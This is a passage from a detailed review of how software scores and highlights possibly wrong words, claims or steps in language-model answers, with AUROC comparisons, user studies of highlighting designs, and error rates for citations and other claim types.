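Zhu and colleagues then tried rewriting the justifications. Numbered steps, simpler language and a more professional style did not reliably raise the score. Making the model's least confident answers sound uncertain did not reliably help either, because the models were often confident in wrong answers. Two methods that added new information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 but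 did not reliably help with factual questions. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and a note appeared beside any that it judged false or could not verify, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. Readers can use these notes as flags, but each note is a verdict on a single claim and depends on the stronger model's ability to identify false claims.

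## How a system decides which words, claims or steps to flag

Flags help only to the extent that the software can predict where the errors are. Most methods give each word, claim or step an uncertainty score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of errors that get flagged) but usually lowers precision (the share of flags that mark real errors), because it also flags more correct text.

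Researchers compare methods without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct item. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, the correct item has the higher uncertainty score in one out of four such pairs.

### Word probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and many systems can report the logarithm of the probability of the one it chose. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these numbers into coloured words in four steps:

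1. Remove punctuation and formatting symbols.
2. Average the log-probabilities of the tokens that make up each word.
3. Calculate the word's uncertainty as 1 − exp(average log-probability).
4. Emphasize the words above a threshold, which the reader can adjust.

A word with a log-probability of −0.1 has an uncertainty of about 0.10, and one with a log-probability of −1 has an uncertainty of about 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second word gets a flag. Averaging over the pieces of a word can hide a doubtful piece. If a surname has three pieces with log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1 and −1, the average is −0.4 and the uncertainty is 0.33, so the surname gets no flag.

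Flagging words by their probability takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. The main weakness is that they measure how predictable a word was, not whether the statement is true. If "doctor" and "physician" are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so whichever word appears has an uncertainty of at least 0.5 even if the profession is right.

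Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used tasks with a single right answer that a program can check, such as multiplying matrices or predicting code output. When they compared small units within an answer, such as the entries of one matrix, many models' uncertainty scores had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Scores for whole lines were more reliable than scores for single entries.

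Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but made their confidence a worse guide to their remaining errors. The paper reports a 23% relative fall in AUROC, for example from 0.80 to about 0.6. These results may not carry over fully to factual prose, because the confidence measures that ranked best on these tasks often differed from those that ranked best on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

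### Claims, with a correction for wording

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed an early way to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. They point out that a model's next word can be uncertain because several kinds of claim could come next, because several wordings could express the same claim, or because several different facts could fill the same place, and that only the last suggests a factual error.

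One system has GPT-4 split the answer into short claims, then matches each claim to its words in the answer. For each word, it substitutes up to ten likely alternatives, one at a time, and a small language model compares each new version with the original. If the new version implies the original, the system treats the two words as having the same meaning. If the new version contradicts the original, the system treats the alternative as stating a competing fact. If the new version does neither, the system ignores the alternative because it belongs to a different kind of claim.

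Corrected probability of a word = probability of the words with the same meaning / probability of the words with the same meaning or a contradictory one

Claim uncertainty = 1 − the product of the corrected probabilities of its words

Suppose a model has written "He became a", and the next word could be "doctor" (probability 0.3), "physician" (0.3), "lawyer" (0.1) or "father" (0.3). If it writes "doctor", the uncorrected uncertainty is 0.70. The correction adds the probabilities of "doctor" and "physician", counts "lawyer" as a competing answer and leaves out "father". The corrected probability is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, so the uncertainty falls to about 0.14.

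On 100 claims that people had checked, the correction raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. On larger sets with automatic labels, it scored between 0.58 and 0.71 across four models, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for uncorrected probabilities. These models are now old. The lowest scores were for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose provider revealed only five alternatives per word.

Splitting an answer into claims also causes problems. For one model, about 5% of the claims did not match the original text. When a word belonged to both a reliable claim and an unreliable one, the system left it unmarked, so a flag could cover only part of a doubtful claim. According to *MUCH* (2025), a test set for claim-level methods, all the methods its researchers knew of relied on people or a prompted language model for splitting.

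Claims are also hard to flag while the answer is still appearing, because the system often has to wait for the end of the sentence. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that entities, such as names, are easier to mark in real time because their boundaries are clearer. But a system that scores only entities can miss errors in how a sentence relates them.

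### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that has no reliable information about a date may give a different one each time it is asked, if its answers are generated with some randomness. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using such disagreement. The simplest splits the original answer into claims and generates more answers to the same prompt. A small model then estimates the probability that each new answer implies each claim, and the average across the new answers is the claim's confidence score. If four of five new answers clearly include a claim and the fifth does not, the claim's confidence is about 0.8 and its uncertainty about 0.2.

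Semantic entropy works differently. The system turns a claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates how spread out the answers are:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If five answers all give the same date in different formats, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If three give one date and two give another, the entropy is 0.67. If all five give different dates, it is 1.61.

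This can go wrong when a question has several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. A model asked for her profession could correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, which looks like disagreement. In their experiment, the question-based methods had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.65 on claims, even when the researchers picked the best version for each model and dataset.

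The simplest method scored between 0.67 and 0.79 across five models and two sets of questions, one on biographies and the other on science and geography facts. More complex methods that mapped the links between claims and answers scored at most about 0.01 higher. Scoring whole sentences was less accurate than scoring claims. An AI grader supplied the reference labels using Wikipedia articles, so its mistakes affect all of these figures.

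In one case, removing the less certain half of the claims raised accuracy from about 72% to 90%. Flagging those claims instead would have caught about 82% of the errors, but the reader would have had to check half the answer, and about 46% of the flagged claims would have been wrong.

Most of the added computation goes into generating the extra answers. Five were usually enough, so the simplest method needs about six additional model runs, including the splitting step. By the paper's formula, the question-based method needs about 176 for an answer with 25 claims, if it asks one question per claim and collects six answers to each. Both methods need only the model's text, so they work even when a provider hides token probabilities, as the service Bouchard and colleagues used for Llama 4 did at the time.

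The simplest method also lowers a claim's score when other answers leave it out. This may help on average, since a model probably repeats well-supported facts more often. But a correct, obscure detail can look doubtful because it appeared only once.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A system can also ask the model for a confidence figure. Villavicencio and colleagues had a model divide each response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, then give each part an uncertainty between 0% and 100%. They adjusted these figures with an existing calibration method and showed them in a diagram. They did not test how well the figures identified wrong steps.

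Amit and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was significantly worse than token probabilities at separating right units from wrong ones across the models and tasks they tested. In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence did better than the question-based methods but worse than checking whether other answers supported the claim.

Asking a model for a simple true-or-false judgement can be even less informative. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report that a 14-billion-parameter model chose "True" for 93.8% of claims, so its answers gave almost no information about which claims to check. Still, asking takes little computation and works with any chatbot.

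### Classifiers trained to predict errors

Developers can train a classifier to combine several signals instead of choosing one. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier for an interface that ranks the passages most worth checking. The classifier scores words, sentences and longer segments using six signals recorded during generation. These signals describe token uncertainty, how close competing tokens came to being chosen, and passage length.

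z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆ + t

Probability that the passage is supported = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Uncertainty score = 1 − this probability

The x values are the six signals on a common scale, the w values are their learned weights, b is a constant, and t adjusts for whether the passage is a word, a sentence or a segment. The uncertainty score is 0.27 when z is 1 and 0.73 when z is −1.

The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 7,059 passages from 150 answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.4 with web search labelled each passage as supported or not. On 30 answers held back for testing, the classifier's AUROC was 0.717 for words, 0.650 for sentences and 0.754 for segments.

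The overall figure, 0.726, is partly due to the classifier ranking segments above words, since 47% of segments were unsupported compared with only 14% of words. The classifier's scores are also not literal probabilities, because training gave supported and unsupported passages equal total weight, although only about 19% of the test passages were unsupported. A score of 0.5 therefore suggests a risk of being unsupported closer to 19% than to 50%.

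U-Lens also uses a language model to check the text for tensions, such as a claim that people observed an object in 1054 and another that astronomers first detected it in 1968. This can catch a contradiction even when every word was predictable, but the paper gives no accuracy figure for this check.

SpanUQ, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, uses the model's internal states, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A small network called a probe takes these numbers from three layers, finds the pieces of text that each make one claim, and scores them. In the paper's example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. "Polish physicist" scores 0.08, and the wrong year scores 0.81 (the correct year is 1903).

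To train the probe, the researchers generated 20 more answers to each prompt. A language model classified each answer as supporting a claim, contradicting it or not mentioning it.

Training label = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

The probe therefore learns to predict how much repeated answers would disagree, without generating them. It adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to process the text. But it needs access to the model's internal states, which users of a commercial chatbot do not normally have, and each model needs its own probe.

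SpanUQ's AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 across five models is far higher than the other results here, but it measures how well the probe predicts disagreement, not truth. About 22% of the claims with high disagreement were factually correct. A better test used 2,000 claims that people had checked, of which 18.6% were wrong. After the researchers removed the 20% that the probe scored as most uncertain, 10.5% of the rest were wrong.

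The table converts results from that test into recall and precision, as if each method had flagged its most uncertain 20% of claims.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 55% | 51% |
| Spread of token probabilities | 35% | 32% |
| Agreement among samples* | 31% | 29% |
| Stated confidence* | 29% | 27% |
| Random flags | 20% | 19% |

The methods with an asterisk gave every claim in an answer the same score, so the table understates how well they could judge individual claims. Even with SpanUQ, about half the flags would be false alarms and 45% of the errors would not be flagged. If SpanUQ flagged 40% of the claims, it would catch about 75% of the errors, but about 65% of its flags would be false alarms.

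### Checking claims against search results

The methods described so far estimate uncertainty from the model's own output or internal states. A search-based system, like Jain and colleagues' checker, instead checks each claim against outside evidence. It can then flag claims that the evidence contradicts or claims for which the search found no support.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. On their 100 human-checked claims, it was right 77.2% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.72. Their corrected word probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.78, but the sample is too small to say which was better, and both used older models. Jain and colleagues' newer checker was right more often, on 87.7% of sentences, but it needed 50 runs for each sentence.

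Search takes time, and it fails when the source does not cover the topic or the system retrieves the wrong page. A system that flags every unsupported claim will therefore mark some correct but obscure facts. Errors in search-based checking also affect research on methods that don't use search, because Mei and colleagues and Bouchard and colleagues both used AI judges with outside sources to decide which claims were right.

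### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Extra work | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Often 0.45–0.7 within an answer (Amit and colleagues) |
| Claims corrected for wording | Probabilities of alternative words | Splitting, plus 3–8% more running time | 0.58–0.71, older models (Fadeeva and colleagues) |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | About six more model runs | 0.67–0.79 (Bouchard and colleagues) |
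| Stated confidence | Text only | One more prompt, or part of the first | No figure for steps |
| Classifier using generation signals | Token probabilities | Training, then very little | 0.65–0.75 (Mei and colleagues) |
| Probe using internal states | Internal states | Training, then under 3% more time | 0.91–0.94, for predicting disagreement (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Search | Text and a source | Splitting, searching and judging | 0.72, older models (Fadeeva and colleagues) |

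The AUROCs come from different models, texts and labels, so small differences between rows mean little. For a product built on someone else's chatbot, the text-only method with the best recent evidence is checking whether several sampled answers agree. A developer with access to the model's internal states can get useful flags from a probe with much less computation.

### Errors that look certain

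Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for Curie's prize and writes "1901" every time. The token probability is high, so the word looks certain. All the samples agree, so the semantic entropy is 0. If asked for its confidence, the model will probably give a high figure. SpanUQ's training labels would also count the claim as certain, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

High-certainty errors are common. *HACK* (2025) examined mistakes on questions that the models could answer correctly in other conditions. Depending on the model, prompt and certainty measure, 9% to 43% of these mistakes came with high certainty. Many correct answers had low certainty, so flagging more answers to catch more errors would also add false alarms.

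The errors that remain in larger models may be harder to flag. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grew, errors that vary between samples became much rarer, while errors that recur in every sample stayed about as common or became more so. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on the recurring errors. Adding a second model's internal states improved detection, because different models often make different mistakes.

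In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) divided confident errors into those that at least one rewording of the question or change of settings corrected and those that none did. They put answers that expressed uncertainty in a third group. Across 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing errors, the detectors flagged the openly uncertain answers more often than the confident errors, though a flag adds little to an answer that already says "I'm not sure". For the errors that no rewording corrected, signals from inside the model were more informative than signals from its output.

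Search can catch a repeated error if the source is right, because the evidence comes from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest saving money by searching only for claims with high uncertainty scores. That would miss errors with low scores, so a system would also have to search for some of the claims that look certain.

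## What highlighted uncertainty does to readers

Even an accurate flag helps only if the reader notices it, understands it and acts on it. Experiments with marked text have had conflicting results. In one, coloured numbers more than doubled the share of people who avoided an AI's mistake. In another, coloured words made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them get more answers right.

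### Marks on words, steps or whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested marks of three sizes on 192 people recruited through Prolific. Most had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with an answer from GPT-4o mini on the screen from the start, as in an ordinary chatbot. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone got the same content, but each group saw the model's uncertainty in a different form:

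- The word group saw a red background behind uncertain words, darker for less probable ones.
- The step group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty percentage.
- The whole-answer group saw one percentage, drawn as a red bar.
- The control group saw no marks.

Before answering, participants could open links in the AI's answer or use a Google search panel. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

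| | No marks | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Final answer right | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8%* | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7%* | No significant change |
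| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |

Word marks made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. According to the paper's text, agreement with wrong answers rose by about 6 points, from 51.7% to 57.3%, but its table shows a rise of 11 points, from 47.2% to 58.3%. Agreement with right answers rose by about 6 points in both. Neither set of figures is evidence that word marks helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

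The extra agreement didn't make people more accurate because the AI was wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people agreed at the rates in the text, they would be right on about 84% of questions with word marks and 79% without. They would still accept more than half of the wrong answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word marks reassure people. They did not test this, but it is plausible because when a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look as if it has been checked. Some participants used the marks to decide what to verify, while others dismissed them as "visual noise".

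The step marks led people to check less. The researchers think participants treated the percentages as a substitute for checking, but the search rates suggest that nearly all the searches they skipped were on answers that were right, which is less worrying. Participants with step marks searched the web on 15.7% of questions when the AI was right and 33.9% when it was wrong, and the second figure is almost the same as the control group's overall rate.

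Link clicks are harder to interpret because the reported rates are inconsistent. The text gives an overall rate of 31.8% with step marks, but 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which cannot average 31.8%. People with step marks still accepted wrong answers about as often as the control group did. Clicking may not have helped much, since some links were broken and one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right.

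Step marks and whole-answer marks also lowered people's confidence in their own answers. This may be an improvement, since people rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 but were right about two thirds of the time.

The experiment can't show whether the size of the mark caused any of these effects, because each group also saw a different kind of display, and the word scores came from token probabilities while the others were percentages the model stated. The researchers left the model's scores unadjusted, including high confidence in wrong answers, because users of current systems would see the same thing.

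### Red numbers in an AI search tool

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. The AI tool cut the time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and both groups were about equally accurate on four routine comparisons. The fifth involved a Toyota 4Runner, and the AI tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Nobody who saw the wrong figure looked it up again, and only 47% of people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

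The second experiment tested whether colours would prompt people to check. All 120 participants used an AI tool and made three comparisons, two routine and one on which the AI was likely to be wrong. A control group saw plain text. A second group saw each measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red marks.

On the hard comparison, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Both differences were significant. Accuracy on the routine comparisons was high in all three groups.

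People improved because they searched again. Among participants whose first search asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours made a useful follow-up search on the hard question, compared with 2 of 19 in the control group. On the routine question before it, the figures were 5 of 24 and 2 of 19. So the colours led to a little more checking when the AI was right and much more when it was wrong.

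The conditions were very favorable, however. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the hard question. The error was therefore usually marked red, correct figures seldom were, and a second search usually returned the right number. The result shows that people will act on a good flag when a second search reliably corrects the error, but not how they would respond to a system that often marks correct numbers or repeats its mistakes. The main result also depends on a single comparison, and more than 40% of the people who saw colors still got it wrong.

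### Two kinds of mark on computer code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that it matters what is marked. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three short, faulty Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. They had ten minutes for each program and could run tests on their code.

Each programmer worked with no marks on one program, marks on improbable tokens on another, and marks on tokens likely to need editing on a third. To find the tokens likely to need editing, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same programs, and they marked every token that at least four out of six of them had changed. They set the threshold for improbable tokens so that almost the same amount of text was marked across the three programs, 205 characters compared with 203 for the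 tokens likely to need editing.

| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of the marks (out of 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Marks on likely edits made people significantly faster than marks on improbable tokens (p = 0.003), but not significantly faster than no marks (p = 0.066). People also added less code with marks on likely edits than with no marks (p = 0.010). The share of tests passed did not differ significantly (p = 0.145), although the time limit and small number of participants could have hidden a real difference. Marks on improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over no marks.

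Marking likely edits also changed what people edited. Programmers left 35.3% of these tokens unchanged when they were marked, compared with 53.5% when the same tokens were unmarked. For improbable tokens, the figures were 73.9% and 76.8%, so colour alone had little effect on where people made changes.

Many of the improbable tokens were correct. They included new variable names and the first words of code sections, where the model could have continued in several acceptable ways. In one program, these marks missed obvious errors, such as "true" and "false" without the capital letters that Python requires. One programmer remembered a mark in every two or three lines and said, "I completely ignored it".

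Even a well-placed mark can lead people to stop looking too soon. In one program, only an extra zero was marked as likely to need editing. Deleting it made the code pass every test but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers who saw this mark submitted the incomplete fix, compared with two of the eleven who saw no marks. Those three also finished sooner on average (6.84 minutes against 7.53). These numbers are too small to show that the mark caused the mistake.

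The marks on likely edits were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already corrected the same programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that developers could train a more general system on records of how programmers edit AI-written code. Their experiment shows what such a system might achieve if it predicted edits nearly as well as these marks did.

### Colouring or hiding doubtful text

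IBM researchers Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, tested whether marks affect people's trust in AI answers. They ran two experiments with a total of 208 people. In the first, 104 IBM employees read an answer about Beyoncé's film roles beside a source text that the researchers told them to treat as accurate. The researchers wrote the answer and made about half of it contradict the source. They also assigned the factuality scores by hand, from 0 (red) to 1 (green).

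Participants rated the plain answer first, then rated marked versions of the same text in three styles:

- colour behind all the text, according to its score
- colour only behind text that scored below 0.5
- a number and a coloured underline for every part

Each style had one version that scored single terms and another that scored whole phrases, for six designs in total. In both experiments, people most liked the design that put colour behind every phrase. They also said it made the answer easier to check than plain text did, and showing the scores increased their trust. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) also reported in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* that trust rose when the interface highlighted the relevant parts of the source or added reference numbers.

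Participants trusted the system more after it marked half of its own answer as doubtful. The scores were accurate because people had written them, and it is reasonable to value a system that reveals its mistakes. The ratings are much weaker evidence about error detection, because participants judged how easy checking felt and had already read the answer and the source once before they saw any colours.

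Readers may find it strange that an AI would display text it considers doubtful, so a designer could remove that text instead. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 people, who each answered four sets of questions after reading an AI-generated answer. The table shows the five versions, using the paper's example of a doubtful detail.

| Version | What the reader saw |
|---|---|
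| Plain | "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" |
| Doubtful text marked | The same sentence, with the move to Paris in orange |
| Reliable text marked | The same sentence, with the architecture studies in blue |
| Doubtful text removed | "He studied architecture [..]" |
| Doubtful text made vague | "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s" |

People trusted the AI more when the doubtful details were missing or vague than in the other versions, and they did not rate these answers lower in quality. Some of the added trust was probably justified, because the altered answers contained fewer errors. Human annotators identified the false statements, and the researchers corrected the vague wording by hand.

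A product would have to rely on automatic scores, which would remove some correct facts and leave some errors. Higher trust could then make readers less likely to question the remaining errors. Hiding text also takes away the reader's chance to correct it. Someone who sees "Paris in 1950" can look up the move and find the right city and year, while "another country in the 1950s" gives them much less to search for.

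### A ranked list with suggested checks

Readers of a long answer may not have time to check every marked passage, so Mei and colleagues designed U-Lens to help them choose which ones to check. It ranks doubtful passages, explains what might be wrong with each one, and suggests what to do next, such as searching a source or asking a different model.

The researchers tested it with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Participants imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate and had to check an AI-written biography, account of an event or scientific explanation. They could make only five checks, and for each one they could open a relevant Wikipedia page, question an AI model, rely on their own knowledge or leave it unresolved. They then wrote a note for the teammate.

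Each person did the task once with U-Lens and once with a simpler interface, which labelled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Both interfaces used the same classifier. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13* |
| Correct judgements about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
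| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes* |
| Time per check | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes* |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 5.56 | 3.94* |
| Effort (out of 7) | 5.06 | 3.94* |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 3.83 | 2.61* |
| Quality of the final note (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.59* |

U-Lens clearly helped people use their checks on real errors. It did not significantly improve their judgement of each passage, but the two results together imply that they found more errors. Based on calculations from the averages, people recognized about 3.5 errors in five checks with U-Lens and between 1.4 and 3.1 with sentence labels. The second figure is a range because the paper does not report how many of the correct judgements were about text without an error.

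Participants sometimes missed errors even when pointed to them. About 97% of the passages they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling every passage wrong would have been 97% accurate. Participants were 72.5% accurate, which means they missed roughly a quarter of the errors.

The 97% figure would probably be lower with more accurate text, because the researchers chose answers with a moderate number of errors and excluded nearly flawless ones. The averages for the checks are arithmetically possible with 16 participants but not with 18, so two people's results may be missing.

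The experiment can't show which part of U-Lens helped, because U-Lens combined smaller targets than the sentence labels with a ranking, explanations and suggested actions. Participants followed the main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks, and ten said the system helped them decide how to phrase a question to a model or what to look for on a web page. Eight complained that the explanations gave too much information. No group saw plain text, so the study also doesn't show how much better people did than they would have without any flags.

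Six participants worried that following the list interrupted their reading and weakened their understanding of the whole answer. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The study counted errors only in the passages that people chose to check, so it would not have detected errors they missed by skipping unmarked sentences.

### What could explain the differences

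The studies differed in how accurate the marks were, what they marked, how easily people could check the text, and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Accuracy of the marks | What had a mark | Ways to check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | The model's own scores, often too confident | Words, steps or whole answers | Links and web search | No gain in accuracy |
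| Spatharioti and colleagues | Arranged to match the error | Measurements | Another AI search | Accuracy rose from 26% to 53–58% on the hard task |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, improbable tokens | Often on correct code | Tokens | Running tests | No measurable benefit |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, likely edits | Close to an answer key | Tokens | Running tests | Less code added, and faster than with improbable tokens |
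| Do and colleagues | Accurate, set by hand | Terms or phrases | A source beside the answer | Higher trust |
| Mei and colleagues | About 97% of checked passages had errors | Words to longer passages | Wikipedia or an AI model | Fewer wasted checks, less time and effort |

The accuracy of the marks is the best-supported explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the programs and the amount of marking almost constant, and only the better-placed marks helped. The explanation also fits Bo and colleagues' finding that marks on improbable words did not significantly improve people's judgement of advice.

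Token probabilities did work in the search experiment, but the researchers applied them only to measurements. There are few ways to write a measurement, so a low probability is more likely than in ordinary prose to reflect uncertainty about the fact rather than the wording. Marking only names, dates and numbers might therefore make probability-based flags more useful, although none of these experiments compared that with marking every word.

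There is less evidence about how much text each mark should cover. Participants in Do and colleagues' study preferred marked phrases to marked terms, and the programmers disliked a single score for a whole piece of code because it did not help them find the error. These findings only show what people preferred. The one experiment here that compared sizes and measured accuracy also changed the scoring method and the display, so it cannot isolate the effect of size. Some forms of whole-answer warning can work. Do and Geyer cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced overreliance and improved people's judgements, whereas the red bar in the medical experiment did neither.

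A flag is also more useful when people can check the text quickly and reliably. A second search usually corrected the figure for the car's cargo space, and U-Lens users could open a Wikipedia page with one click. Participants in the medical experiment could search the whole web, but their questions were difficult and outside their expertise. Better flags might have led them to search more without getting many more answers right.

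Trust ratings are a poor guide to whether flags work. In the search experiment, colours doubled accuracy on the hard question, but people's ratings of the tool's reliability did not change significantly. In the medical experiment, word marks increased agreement with the AI, but stated confidence in its answers stayed almost the same (3.62 out of 5 with marks, 3.58 without).

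## Warnings about kinds of claims that are often wrong

A flag can also depend on what kind of claim a sentence makes. The system marks every date, or every quotation, literature reference or newly introduced fact, because claims of that type are often wrong. It doesn't estimate whether a particular date is wrong, so it needs no token probabilities or repeated answers and works with any chatbot. It also flags some errors that uncertainty scores miss, such as a wrong year that the model gives every time.

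The disadvantage is that correct and incorrect dates get the same mark, so the reader learns which claims to check but not which ones are false.

### Building the list

To build a list of claim types that are often wrong, a developer collects past answers, splits them into claims, and labels each claim with its type and whether it is right or wrong. The error rate for a type is the share of its claims that are wrong. The developer then chooses a cut-off and flags every type with an error rate above it. The figures below are invented.

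| Claim type | Claims | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature references | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Quotations | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Numbers and dates | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Everything else | 600 | 15 | 2.5% |

With a cut-off of 15%, the system flags references and quotations. It marks 100 of the 1,000 claims and catches 25 of the 70 errors, so recall is 36% and precision is 25%. With a cut-off of 5%, it also flags numbers and dates. Recall rises to 79%, but the reader has 400 marked claims to deal with, and only 14% of them are errors.

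The system marks every claim of a listed type, so its precision for that type equals the type's error rate. Recall also depends on how common the type is. In this example, numbers and dates are wrong less often than references, but they account for twice as many errors because they are more common.

Broad types of claim can hide large differences in accuracy, since a model may get dates right in biographies but wrong in case law. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) broke down mistakes in AI fact-checking more finely, calculating error rates for single features of a claim, such as a quotation, numerical data or a topic, and then for combinations of features. It left out combinations with too few examples, because a handful of claims can produce a very high or low error rate by chance.

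### Recent error rates

The best recent figures are for references, and they depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an error:

- *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same academic-writing prompts and counted references that it could not match to a real publication.
- *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checked each field of a reference entry, such as the venue and the volume number.
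- Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight versions of ChatGPT respond to 92 legal drafting prompts. They counted a citation as wrong if the case did not exist or if the citation led to a case with a different name.
- *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted mentions of software packages that do not exist.
- Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding over several turns of conversation. Outside coding, they counted a claim as wrong if its cited source was wrong or did not support it.

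| Type of claim | Model | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Academic references (*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*) | GPT-5-mini | 11.4% |
| | Nine other models | 23.3% to 56.8% |
| Reference entries not fully correct (*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*) | Gemini 3 Flash | 46% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% |
| | GPT-5 | 54% |
| Legal case citations (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 | 6.57% |
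| Software package names (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*) | Five models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4-mini | 3.63% to 5.02% |
| Answers to hard questions (Fan and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | About 30% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 without it | About 60% |

The high error figures for reference entries mostly reflect missing fields. Even GPT-5, which had the highest fabrication rate, fabricated only 2.2% of fields. The legal figure, by contrast, understates the problem. Liu and colleagues describe it as a lower bound because they did not count real cases cited for something the court never said.

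None of these studies gives a comparable rate for dates, numbers or quotations in ordinary answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives a hint about numbers. Experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five errors, all small departures from the guideline. For example, two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another wrongly excluded 130 from a blood-pressure target. After adjusting for how they had picked the claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. Numbers may therefore be worth rechecking even after a checker has accepted them, but five errors are far too few to calculate a rate by type.

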